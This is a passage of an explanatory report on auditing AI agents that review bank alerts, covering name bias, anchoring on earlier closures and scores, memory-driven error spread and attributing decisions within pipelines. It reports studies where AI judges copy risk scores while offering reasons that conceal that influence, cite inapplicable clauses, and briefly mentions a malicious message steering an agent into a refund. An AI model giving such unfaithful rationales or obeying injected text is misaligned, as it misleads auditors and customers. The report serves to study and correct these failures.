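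Their method splits the effect of a protected attribute, such as country, into two paths. The indirect path runs through behaviour, when people in different countries make different kinds of payments and the model responds to the payments. The direct path is whatever remains when behaviour stays the same. Let *Y*(*a*, *m*) be the model's decision for country *a* and behaviour *m*, and let *M*(*a*) be the behaviour expected in country *a*. For a change from country *b* to country *a*, with E for the average over transactions,

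indirect effect = E[*Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*))] − E[*Y*(*a*, *M*(*b*))]

direct effect = E[*Y*(*a*, *M*(*b*))] − E[*Y*(*b*, *M*(*b*))]

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Multerer and colleagues generally treat the direct effect as unfair and the indirect effect as potentially acceptable.

They applied this to three conventional machine-learning models trained on about five million simulated transactions, with the United States as the comparison country. For a typical country, the simplest model's flagging rate was about 49% higher than the US rate, and differences in behaviour accounted for almost all of the gap. A second model depended much more on the country label. For accounts labelled Saudi Arabia, the direct effect of the label alone added 5.9 times the US rate. Laundering was more than four times as common under that label as under the US one, so the model may have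 learned a pattern that was present in its data. Because the data were simulated, these differences are not evidence about the real countries.

The second model also gained the most accuracy from the added country and behaviour data. Its F1 score rose from 0.20 to 0.42, so a bank that removed the country information might catch fewer launderers. The third model detected laundering best and hardly depended on country, which suggests the trade-off is avoidable.

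These models produce scores without notes, but the distinction is useful for agents too. Changing the café owner's name while keeping his transactions the same measures the direct path. Changing his country of residence is a different test, and an effect there might be legitimate if the bank's policy treats residence as a risk factor.

A bank can't make this distinction by reading notes. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for identifying money mules, people who move criminal money through their accounts. Its model has no data on gender or ethnicity but uses age, country of domicile and the geography of transactions, which the paper describes as possible proxies that need monitoring. A language model then writes up each case, and people periodically review its text for discriminatory framing. That review might catch a prejudiced remark, but it would pass both notes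 in the café owner's case.

### Whether hiding names would help

The agent hardly needs the café owner's name to review his cash deposits. The bank could replace the name with a customer number, which would remove the most obvious signal of his background with little downside. Removing only an explicit nationality or gender field and leaving the name would be less effective.

*Obscured but Not Erased* (Pelosio, Batra and colleagues, 2025), a study by NatWest researchers, tested models for nationality bias with questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two people had been arrested for links to organised crime. The text didn't contain the answer, so the correct response was "unknown". When first names replaced nationalities, the models made fewer stereotyped errors, but the error rate was still 68% of its original level for GPT-4o and 76% for GPT-4o-mini. These models are old, and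 answering a trick question is not much like reviewing an alert.

Rozado found something similar for gender in the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), a think-tank report. Most models slightly favoured women in decisions such as promotions and loans, and removing the gender field reduced the difference without eliminating it, probably because the names remained. The effect of ethnicity was extremely small and disappeared when the ethnicity field was removed, even though the experiment had also varied the names. The order of candidates in the prompt had a much clearer effect.

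Removing customers' names may not stop ethnicity from influencing a decision. Karvonen and Marks took the names off résumés and added membership of an alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A bank file contains many similar clues, including the names of relatives who send money, payments to a place of worship, and the name of the customer's business.

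In sanctions screening, the name is part of the evidence. Some of Huyut's innocent customers shared a listed person's birth date, so an agent that could not see their names would have had no grounds for closing their alerts. To keep names from influencing the decision, the bank could split the work into two steps. The first would compare the names and pass on only "same", "variant" or "different", and the second would decide from that label and the birth dates.

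The first step could still treat names unequally. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) asked models whether two names referred to the same person, using 601 pairs that could be written in either Latin letters or Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recognised 35.1% of the true matches in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari. It was right about more than 98% of the pairs that were different people. In sanctions screening, a model like this would tend to clear people who are on the list, especially when their names were in Devanagari.

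Much of that problem can be fixed. In a related test with Malayalam script, the model's scores still mostly ranked true matches above false ones, but it accepted very few true matches because its cut-off score was too high. Gopal and colleagues found that adjusting the cut-off closed most of the gap between the model's answers and what a probe could recover from its internal activations. A bank could make this adjustment if it tested each script separately, but a single accuracy figure for all customers would hide the need for it. The adjustment can't help with names that the screening software never flags, such as the Turkish spellings in Huyut's study.

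Karvonen and Marks tried another approach, which leaves the name in the text and reduces its influence inside the model. They found a direction *u* in the model's internal activations that separates, for example, Black from white candidates, and the midpoint *b* between the two groups along it. They then moved every activation *v* to that midpoint:

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)·*u*

The term ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far the activation lies along the direction. With this edit for both race and gender, the differences in interview rates usually fell below one point and always below 2.5, even when the only clue was a college. The models' MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a bank could use it on an open-weight model but not on one it reaches through a vendor's API.

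Nobody seems to have tried this edit on sanctions alerts. It might let an agent compare two spellings of an Arabic name without treating the customer as suspicious because the name is Arabic. But knowing that a name is Arabic also helps the agent judge whether two Latin spellings are equivalent, so the bank would have to check that the edit did not cause the agent to miss more listed people.

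## Earlier alert outcomes, scores and reviewer labels as unstated influences

An agent that never saw the café owner's name would still see that the bank had closed his last alert. The earlier closure is harder to deal with than the name because an investigator should know that the bank has looked at this customer before. It becomes a problem when the agent adopts the old decision and then finds other reasons for it.

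An anchor is an earlier score, label or outcome that pulls a new decision towards it. The term comes from psychology. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what share of African countries were in the UN. People guessed 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45% when it had stopped at 65.

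Nobody seems to have measured how strongly past outcomes anchor decisions on bank alerts. The best evidence comes from refund requests, message screening, comparisons of summaries, and code review.

### Where earlier judgements enter the file

The agent that Torres and colleagues propose has access to the customer's prior alerts, a risk score and similar past cases, and it may cite any of them. Oracle's product notes, *Red Flag Investigation*, describe a commercial agent that also analyses prior cases. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) presents a system that drafts suspicious activity reports and stores earlier narratives and outcomes to keep new ones consistent.

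Two more anchors depend on how the bank organises the work. An agent that reviews an alert second may see the first reviewer's label, and an agent that handles many alerts in one conversation sees its own earlier verdicts. Each kind of anchor also has a legitimate use.

| Anchor | Proper use as evidence | Undue pull |
|---|---|---|
| Past disposition on the same customer | Leads the agent to facts that an earlier reviewer established, such as till receipts | The agent closes the alert because the bank closed the last one |
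| Outcomes of similar cases | Show how the bank applies its policy to particular facts | The agent copies the outcome although the facts differ |
| Risk score | Summarises patterns across many customers that the agent cannot see | The agent adopts the score as its conclusion, or counts the same deposits twice |
| First reviewer's label | Shows which points need checking | The second review repeats the first, and the bank counts it as independent |
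| Agent's own earlier verdict | On the same alert, shows what new documents have changed | Verdicts on other customers shift the standard for this one |

If an upstream model calculated its score from the same deposits that the agent then reads, the agent may count that evidence twice. A score can influence decisions very strongly. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) examines a cryptocurrency-monitoring pipeline in which the model mostly followed the score even when the evidence stayed identical.

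### Past outcomes and past facts pull in opposite directions

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured separately how the facts of past cases and the decisions recorded for them influence a model. They gave the model a written policy, a customer's request and three past cases, and told it to approve or deny the request. The policies paraphrased nine real ones, including Steam's rules on game refunds. The 65 requests were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had approved each one in some of four tries and denied it in others.

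The past cases were near-copies of the request with one to five details changed. For each request, the team wrote three cases whose facts supported approval and three whose facts supported denial. They showed each set with "approve" as the recorded decision, with "deny" as the recorded decision, or with no recorded decision. The table gives the share of requests that DeepSeek's model approved.

| Recorded decision on the past cases | Their facts supported approval | Their facts supported denial |
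|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

The effect of the recorded decision, *L*, is the average difference between the top and bottom rows. The effect of the facts, *F*, is the difference between the two columns in the middle row:

*L* = ½ [(44.1 − 5.6) + (73.6 − 28.7)] = 41.7 points

*F* = 33.1 − 59.2 ≈ −26 points

Changing "deny" to "approve" on the old cases made approval of the new request much more likely, but old cases with stronger facts made it less likely. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model compares the cases, so a customer who has played a game for three hours looks worse next to three who each played for less than two hours, Steam's limit for an automatic refund.

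Such comparisons could help the model notice a real weakness in the request. To check, the team asked three people to judge 40 of the requests. The facts lowered approval by 24.6 points on requests the people would have approved and by 23.3 points on those they would have denied, so the facts did more than correct the model's mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Luna showed similar effects of 32.7 and −21.0 points. On a second set of invented policies, the recorded decision moved Claude Haiku 5.5 by 30.9 points. Switching on DeepSeek's reasoning reduced the effect on those policies from 55.1 to 37.5 points but also made the model much stricter overall, which may explain part of the reduction.

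When the past cases resembled a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell from 42.7 points to 9.0, while the effect of the facts hardly changed. This is a concern for the café owner, because an earlier alert on the same customer is about the closest match in a bank's files. Near-copies could also change decisions that were not close calls. Without past cases, Luna gave the same answer in all six tries on 45 of the requests, yet the recorded decisions still moved its approval rate on those requests by 27.2 points.

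The models' stated reasons sometimes mentioned the influence of past cases. In one run, DeepSeek's model approved a refund and its reason referred to "similar past cases". The researchers did not count these mentions. They searched 2,340 reasons for details found only in the past cases and flagged 48, but that search would miss a general reference to precedent. The study therefore shows how strongly past outcomes influence decisions, but not how often the explanations omit that influence. Young's hint tests are better evidence on omission, since models acknowledged the hint about their own earlier answer less often than any other hint.

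### An earlier score or label from another reviewer

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested what happens when a reviewer sees the result of an earlier review. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Each text appeared under three conditions:

- with no information about earlier reviews
- with a line stating that the text was a revision
- with that line, an attempt number and an earlier score

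The earlier score was a random number below 4. It revealed nothing about the text, though the prompt presented it as genuine.

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in the third condition than in the first. The drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Part of the drop could come from the attempt number, which the third condition added along with the score.

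It is unclear how much the value of an earlier score matters. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no earlier review, 4.80 when told the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it also saw an earlier score. An earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. On one summary, though, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27.

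Their second experiment, which is closer to compliance work, used 441 items from a system that screens messaging campaigns for prohibited content. An older model had classified about half of them correctly, and people had supplied the right labels. GPT-4.1 then reviewed the items.

The older model got 222 items wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it saw no earlier label, 23.0% when told only that this was a revision, and 11.3% when it saw the wrong label. For the 219 items the older model got right, the researchers made up a wrong label, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

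A bank has much the same arrangement when an agent checks alerts that another reviewer has closed. If the agent sees the first disposition, the second review will catch fewer mistakes, and the two matching decisions in the file will look like stronger evidence than they are.

The team tried two changes to the prompt, with mixed results. On the single summary in the scoring test, the earlier review lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 points with the original prompt, 0.63 when the model had to reason step by step, and 0.46 when the prompt warned it to disregard earlier scores. On the screening items that the older model had got right, the warning eliminated the average loss of accuracy. On those it had got wrong, a wrong label reduced corrections from 29.7% to 22.5% even with the warning. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave out irrelevant information.

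### Labels on texts of equal quality

More reasoning does not reliably stop a label from influencing a decision. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open-weight models compare two summaries of the same document, both written by one language model. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The researchers then labelled the first summary as written by a language model and the second as produced by an older method.

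They compared three procedures. In the first, a plain judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, a structured judge considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, the judge wrote notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts, then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer change. The table shows the ranges across the five models.

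| Procedure | Ties without labels | Chose the first summary without labels | Chose the first summary with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 46% to 55% | 75% to 100% |
| Structured reasoning | 71% to 84% | 10% to 21% | 66% to 92% |
| Locked evidence | 82% to 94% | 3% to 9% | 4% to 9% |

By the paper's measure, the labels shifted 29% to 51% of verdicts with the plain judge, 55% to 71% with structured reasoning, and about 1% or less with locked evidence. The shift was larger with structured reasoning partly because the plain judge, which never declared a tie, already chose the first summary about half the time without labels. When the labels favoured that summary, three of the five models chose it every time as plain judges, so their shift could not have been larger. For four of the five models, the structured judge still chose the favoured summary less often than the plain judge did.

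The labels still had an effect despite the criteria. The structured judge correctly called most pairs ties without labels, but with them it usually found reasons to prefer the first summary, and its explanations would have referred to accuracy and fluency. A compliance agent that works through a checklist could similarly find reasons on the checklist to agree with an earlier closure.

The study has other weaknesses. When the researchers swapped the labels, the plain judge still mostly chose the same summary, which a simple preference for one label cannot explain. They tested only models with seven to nine billion parameters and gave no confidence intervals. The locked-evidence procedure did well largely by declaring ties, which an agent that must either close or escalate an alert cannot do.

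### A run of earlier verdicts

The outcomes of earlier customers' alerts might also influence how an agent decides the next one. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested 12 models on yes-or-no questions about computer code, forum comments and meals. Each question came either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 answered questions. The earlier answers were 90% "no" in some conversations, 90% "yes" in others, and evenly split in the rest.

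On average, the history shifted answers by about five percentage points. The most common answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, question and history, although some of those changes must be due to chance. Five earlier questions had about as much effect as 50, so a bank could not solve the problem by using shorter batches.

The average shift was 13.5 points on items where a model's answers had varied most in fresh conversations, compared with 4.1 points where it had always given the same answer. In alert review, this would mean that the clearest cases were affected fairly little and that borderline cases, where a careful decision matters most, were the most exposed to these influences.

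Temkit reports that the shift was towards "no" and that negative histories had the larger effect, but the direction is doubtful. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B initially had only a 13% and a 14% probability of answering "yes" to the code questions, so "no" had little room to rise. Yet the measured change across the two models was 32 points after five mostly negative answers and 39 after 50, which makes sense only if "no" became less likely. Temkit's direct measurements of both models' probabilities also found that "yes" became more likely after both mostly negative and mostly positive histories. The study is better evidence that earlier verdicts affect later ones than of the direction of the effect.

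The bank can easily avoid this influence by giving each alert its own conversation. It would lose almost no useful information, because verdicts on other customers are rarely evidence about the current one.

### How a wrong closure becomes a precedent

The café owner's own history is different, because the bank keeps it and adds to it. Suppose he really is structuring his deposits, but an analyst in a hurry closed the first alert as "cash-intensive business". The agent sees that closure, closes the second alert, and writes "consistent with seasonal takings". When a third alert arrives, the file holds two closures with different reasons. The agent closes this alert too and writes "established deposit pattern, reviewed twice without concern".

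Each note gives a new and ordinary reason, so the file seems to hold three judgements that support one another. If the agent followed the first closure both times, only the analyst ever decided anything. Suppose a reviewer starting afresh would wrongly close an alert like this one time in five. Three independent reviewers would all make that mistake with a probability of

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

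or less than 1%. If the second and third decisions simply copy the first, the probability is 20%. An examiner who took the notes for independent judgements would be far too confident in them.

Wrongly closing an earlier alert may also make an agent more likely to close a new one than a correct closure would. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the approval rate was 44.1% when past cases deserved approval and had received it, and 73.6% when they deserved denial but were recorded as approved. The weak facts of the old cases made the new request look better by comparison, and the recorded approvals also made approval more likely. If alerts work the same way, an earlier alert that the bank should have escalated makes the new deposits look normal, and its "closed" label makes the agent still more likely to close the new alert.

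Research on agents with memory shows how such errors can spread. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more a new task resembled a stored record, the more the agent's output resembled the output in that record. They compared several rules for what the agent should store, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the success rate for each rule.

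| What the agent added to its memory | Health-record queries | Driving | Identifying network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every result made two of the three agents perform worse than storing nothing, while storing only correct results made all three perform better. The effect was small for detecting network attacks, the task most like alert review. A bank's case system resembles the setup that stores every result, since it keeps every disposition. The bank could not easily switch to storing only correct results, because it seldom learns whether a closure was right.

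Correcting the original mistake may not stop an agent from repeating it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which a stored lesson influences how an agent acts, the action is recorded in memory, and the agent later draws the same wrong lesson from that record. Deleting the first lesson leaves the later ones in place. They found associations between older and newer lessons that fit this account but do not prove it. In the café owner's case, the account would imply that reversing the analyst's closure still left "consistent with seasonal takings" in the file for the next agent to find.

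### Why an agent should still read the history

Hiding earlier outcomes, scores and reviewer labels from the agent would cause other problems. An investigator who ignored the case history would ask the café owner for the same receipts again, and might miss that his explanation had changed since last year. Repeated alerts can also be a warning sign, since three rounds of deposits just below $10,000 are harder to explain than one. Customers also have some claim to consistent treatment.

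Past cases can improve decisions too. Yao and colleagues tested DeepSeek's model on 24 cases with a definite answer that took one step of arithmetic, such as counting days against a deadline. It got 79.9% right without past cases and 93.8% right with three correctly decided ones. When the past cases had wrong decisions attached, it still got 81.2% right. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that earlier scores can help human raters calibrate when individual ratings are noisy. Their experiment used random scores, whereas a bank's risk score should contain real information.

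This argument is strongest for the facts in the history. If the analyst saw till receipts that matched the deposits, the agent should weigh those receipts as evidence. The label "closed" is only the analyst's opinion of that evidence. It adds information when the analyst knew something that isn't in the file, for instance from a visit to the café, but then the agent needs to know what the analyst knew.

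### Ways to limit the pull

The bank could show the agent the facts of earlier alerts and withhold the dispositions. Yao and colleagues tested this and several alternatives on requests under their invented policies. They stored past cases, made a quarter of the recorded decisions wrong, and measured how far the model's decisions moved toward the errors, compared with its decisions when all the records were correct. They placed the errors at random in one version and in the cases that the search ranked highest in the other.

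| What the model received | Shift with random errors | Shift with errors in the top-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases with recorded decisions | 18.3 points | 40.2 points |
| The same, taking the majority of four runs | 17.6 | 43.1 |
| The same, with an instruction to work out each past decision again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Facts of the past cases only | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Past cases that a model had decided again | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |
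| No past cases | 7.8 | 18.6 |

The last row is easy to misread because a model with no past cases cannot follow a wrong record, yet its decisions still differ from those it makes when shown correct records. A shift of that size therefore does not show that the errors had an effect.

Running the alert several times and taking the majority did not help, because the same wrong records influenced every run. Telling the model to work out past decisions again helped little when the errors were in the most relevant cases. Withholding the decisions worked much better and did not seem to reduce accuracy. On 44 other cases with clear answers, the model got 96.2% right when it saw only the facts of past cases, 94.7% with the partly wrong records, and 89.4% with no past cases.

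Having a model decide the old cases again also reduced the shift but introduced new errors. The measure the team had chosen in advance counted those errors too, and by that measure the reduction fell short of their 70% target.

To withhold the disposition in a real file, the bank would have to remove both the disposition field and the analyst's old rationale, while keeping the receipts and dates. Otherwise, the analyst's phrase "cash-intensive business" would reveal that the bank had closed the alert. Even then, comparison with past facts can distort decisions, as it did in the refund experiment.

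A second option is to have the agent decide before it sees the earlier outcome. It would list the evidence with references to the file and record a provisional disposition. Then it would read the history and make a final decision, and the bank would keep both decisions. The final decision could still follow the earlier outcome. In one of Tapwal and colleagues' tests, judges saw misleading labels, gave a verdict, and then saw the true labels. The plain and structured judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, compared with 5% to 22% for the judge with locked evidence.

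Even so, the two-stage record would be useful because it would show reviewers changes that a single final note would hide. If the agent moved from "escalate" to "close" after reading that the bank had closed the last alert, a reviewer could ask what in the history justified the change.

The bank could also improve what it stores. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) proposes storing each past decision with the evidence that supports it, and each lesson with the conditions under which it does and does not apply. The record of a closed alert on the café might then read "June deposits matched the till receipts; check again if deposits exceed receipts". The next agent could test that reason against the new deposits, which it could not do if the record said only "cash-intensive business".

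Requiring the agent to state how much weight it gave the earlier outcome is the weakest option on its own, because the agent would write that statement the same way it writes the rest of the note, and it could be just as unfaithful. But the statement would give the bank a specific claim to test. If the agent wrote "earlier closure given no weight", the bank could remove the closure, run the alert several times, and see whether the agent still closed it.

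## Which part of an agent pipeline makes the decision

Even if a bank could show that the earlier closure did not influence its language model, the model might not have decided the alert. Alert systems usually combine a scoring model, fixed rules, one or more language models and a human reviewer. The language model normally writes the case note, but any of the other components may have determined the outcome.

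Each component has a clear role in the money-mule system at the Singapore bank OCBC, which *Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes. The system scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and those scoring 0.8 or higher become alerts. A language model then receives the score and the ten variables that contributed most to it, and describes the red flags for analysts, who make the final decision. The description may influence an analyst, but it doesn't affect which customers the system flags. When the language model also gives a verdict, it is harder to tell which component made the decision.

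### When a rule and a model both call for escalation

Suppose the café owner's alert has a score of 0.86, and a fixed rule escalates every alert above 0.8. A language model receives the score and the deposits, recommends escalation, and writes "repeated cash deposits just under the reporting threshold". The system escalates an alert if either the score meets the rule or the model recommends escalation.

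The bank can test whether the outcome depends on a rule or on the model's recommendation by switching off each in turn and running the alert again.

| What is running | If the model recommends escalation | If the model recommends closing |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and model | Escalate | Escalate |
| Model only | Escalate | Close |
| Rule only | Escalate | Escalate |
| Neither | Close | Close |

If the model recommends closing, the outcome depends on the rule alone, and a reviewer would probably notice that the note argues against the disposition. If the model recommends escalation, the note and the disposition agree, but switching off either the model or the rule alone would not change the outcome. The decision is overdetermined, meaning that either cause would have been enough, so testing one component at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

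A standard measure of responsibility handles this case:

responsibility = 1 / (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other components that must change before a given component makes a difference. The rule makes a difference only when the model is off, and the model only when the rule is off, so *k* is 1 for both and each has a responsibility of 1/2. When the rule alone decides, its *k* is 0 and its responsibility is 1.

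The bank still wouldn't know whether the model had judged the deposits or copied the score. To find out, it could switch off the rule and show the model the same deposits with a score of 0.3. If the model then recommended closing the alert, both verdicts depended on the score, and the reason in the note would not have been enough to produce the first one.

A human reviewer is also a component of the pipeline. An analyst who approves every recommendation has no effect on the outcomes, even though they sign every case file.

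### Auditing a cryptocurrency pipeline

*Who Makes the Decision?* applies this kind of test to a research pipeline that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. The pipeline works in six steps:

1. One model scores the transaction, and another scores the wallets linked to it.
2. An investigator agent gathers evidence with a limited number of tool calls.
3. A compliance agent retrieves clauses from six regulatory documents.
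4. A language model called the judge, usually Llama 3.1 8B, gives a verdict and cites clauses.
5. A gate cancels the judge's flag if the cited clauses do not support it.
6. A fixed rule, the override, flags the transaction anyway if a linked wallet scores at least 0.90.

The researchers used Elliptic++, a public dataset of about 203,000 real Bitcoin transactions described by anonymous features. They chose 120 cases, of which 80 were licit transactions and 40 were "hard cases" linked to illicit wallets. Only 8 of the hard cases were themselves illicit transactions.

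They kept the evidence for each case fixed and calculated the probability of a flag, *v*(*S*), for every set *S* of components that could be running. The credit for component *i* is its Shapley value, a weighted average of the difference it makes when added to each set of the others:

φᵢ = Σ *w*(*S*) · [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The weights *w* treat every order of switching on the components as equally likely. A component that cancels flags gets negative credit. The credits add up to the pipeline's average probability of flagging a case, which was 0.587.

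| Cases | Override | Judge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 |
| 80 licit transactions | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 |
| 40 hard cases | +0.775 | 0 | 0 |

The override accounted for about 94% of the total. The judge, which wrote the justifications, contributed almost nothing. It flagged only licit transactions, and the gate cancelled most of those flags.

The judge's citations were no more informative. In a separate test on invented cases with the score hidden, the researchers swapped in clauses that did not apply. The judge still flagged 90% of the cases that described violations. Across all cases with the wrong clauses, 50 of its 123 flags quoted an inapplicable clause verbatim, and every quotation passed the pipeline's citation check.

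The override produced every flag on new transactions that the detector had cleared, but it was not accurate. The pipeline flagged 12 of 26 illicit transactions and 18 of 48 licit ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results were somewhat better on simulated bank transfers, which are closer to a bank's alerts. There, the pipeline flagged 7 of 20 difficult laundering cases, 6 of them through a substitute for the wallet rule, and 1 of 40 low-scoring licit transfers.

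At first, the judge looked even less important because the server was silently cutting off long prompts. When the researchers reproduced this fault with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of cases and received no measurable credit. An auditor who saw only the final decisions could have concluded that the judge was harmless, without noticing that its prompts were cut off.

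### Separating a biased judge from a rule

The researchers then tested the judge alone, with the gate and override switched off. They gave it the same evidence with a score of either 0.10 or 0.90. Some cases were readable accounts of money laundering or of matching innocent behaviour, and others were real Bitcoin transactions with anonymous features. The judge received either the pipeline's own prompt, which instructed it to match its verdict to a risk tier based on the score, or a neutral prompt, which described the score as an uncertain estimate. The table shows how many percentage points the flag rate rose when the score changed from 0.10 to 0.90.

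| Judge | Readable cases, pipeline prompt | Readable cases, neutral prompt | Bitcoin, pipeline prompt | Bitcoin, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

Qwen2.5 14B never flagged anything under those conditions, so the last zero is not a sign of independence. These models are old, and the pipeline's prompt all but instructed them to produce this result. Following a fairly good detector is also reasonable when the other features are unreadable. But Llama 3.1 8B, the judge the pipeline normally used, followed the score in 96% of calls even when readable evidence pointed the other way.

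With the full pipeline running, the judge flagged no cases at a score of 0.3 and all of them at 0.7. This is the anchoring seen in single judges, but in a pipeline a fixed rule may use the same score. Here, the rule for escalating a flagged case to a suspicious activity report also switches at 0.70. Someone who sees only the outcomes could mistake a biased judge and a fixed rule for two reviewers who agree.

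To separate them, the researchers gave the judge and the rules different scores. Let *Y*(*r*, *j*) be the outcome when the rules use score *r* and the judge sees score *j*. For a rise from *s* to *s*′,

effect through the judge = E[*Y*(*s*, *s*′)] − E[*Y*(*s*, *s*)]

effect through the rules = E[*Y*(*s*′, *s*)] − E[*Y*(*s*, *s*)]

where E averages over cases and runs. Although the judge's verdict depended almost entirely on the score, changing the score it saw moved the final flag rate by only 3.7 points, because the gate rejected nearly all its flags and the override decided the rest. A test of the judge alone would have found a serious bias, and a test of the whole pipeline would have found almost none.

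In the café example, raising the score from 0.3 to 0.86 only where the rule reads it would cause an escalation. If the model copies the score, raising it only where the model reads it would also cause one. Each change has an effect of 1, but making both changes also has an effect of 1, because an alert can escalate only once. A bank therefore can't treat the two effects as shares of a total.

The researchers also found that one part made the decision and another wrote about it in two other published systems. In OCR-APT, a detector selects suspected cyberattacks and a language model writes reports on them. When the researchers gave the model all 26 candidates, including 18 harmless ones, it reported every one as an attack. RiskTagger labels cryptocurrency addresses. Injecting high-risk tags changed the model's suspicion grade for 21 of 40 addresses but changed the final label for at most two,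 because the code gave every grade the same label. Both tests were small and used a Llama 8B model instead of the systems' original models.

### Hiding the score from the judge

The audit proposes a "blind-first" structure, in which the judge gives its verdict without seeing any score and the wallet rule runs separately. A person reviews the case if the judge and the rule disagree or if the gate does not support a flag. The table compares this structure with the original on the same 120 cases, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B as judges.

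| Judge and structure | High-scoring licit cases the judge flagged | Low-scoring licit cases the judge flagged | Licit cases sent to a person | Illicit cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 86% | 0% | 50% | 35% |
| Llama, blind-first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen, original | 57% | 0% | 57% | 45% |
| Qwen, blind-first | 72% | 37% | 73% | 100% |

Without the score, Llama flagged everything, so its earlier verdicts had come from the score. Qwen did better, sending all 8 illicit transactions to a person, but it also sent 73% of the licit ones. Few banks would accept that many reviews, so the structure is more useful for showing what a judge contributes than for reducing the workload.

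Qwen also flagged high-scoring licit cases more often than low-scoring ones, even though it couldn't see the scores. The investigator agent had seen them when it gathered the evidence, and details such as the number of wallet lookups and tool errors predicted fairly well whether a case had a high or low score. A bank that wanted an independent verdict would have to hide the score from every agent that prepares the evidence, as well as from the one that decides.

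### Tracing a decision to one step

Attribution can also go wrong within a single agent. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a malicious message, decides to issue a refund, and then calls the refund tool. The tool call carries out the refund, but the agent decided on it one step earlier. Reading the log is a poor way to find that step. On a 2025 benchmark that Shah cites, the best language-model reviewers identified the step responsible for a failure only about 14% of the time.

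Shah's alternative is to redo one step with the same model, let the agent continue from there, and see how often the outcome changes. But redoing an early step also means redoing everything after it. If the bank restarted the café alert from a trivial opening step, a later search might return different records and change the decision, making the opening step seem responsible.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) demonstrates the problem on an artificial four-step chain, where a step with no influence gets the same score as the decisive one. Reusing the original random draws in the later steps reduces the irrelevant step's effect to zero. However, the decisive step also scores zero in about one run in ten, because its direct and indirect effects cancel. In an agent, this could happen if a retrieved record supported approval but also caused a later check to raise a flag.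 A zero effect in a single replay therefore doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant.

The right method also depends on the question. *Who Makes the Decision?* simulates an extra rule that clears some flags. In eight combinations of case and model, the gate had already cancelled every flag, so the rule was not responsible for the outcome. Its Shapley value was still −1/6, because that value is an average that includes runs with the gate switched off. A team validating the system needs this average, but an examiner asking about one customer needs to know what happened in that case.

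### What the bank has to log

All of these tests require records from inside the pipeline, and a bank may have those records but be unable to use them. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. The system logged its tool calls, but auditors couldn't match them to individual cases until the team added the case number to every call. The team also had to record the messages between agents, because no single model call contained the whole decision.

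*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that logs also often omit retries, approvals and handoffs, and that one missing field can make it impossible to tell whether an agent followed a policy. If the log has no field for approvals, for example, nobody can check a rule that requires approval. For the café owner's alert, the bank would need at least the following.

| What to log | Example | What it helps establish |
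|---|---|---|
| Inputs to each component | The rule and the model both received the score of 0.86 | Whether two verdicts came from one source |
| Every intermediate verdict | Rule: escalate; model: escalate | Whether either would have been enough |
| Overrides and gates, including those that did nothing | Threshold 0.8, rule fired; no gate | Which verdicts took effect |
| Handoffs | The agent that gathered the evidence had seen the score | Whether the score had an indirect influence |
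| Human actions | The analyst approved the recommendation without changes | Whether the review altered anything |
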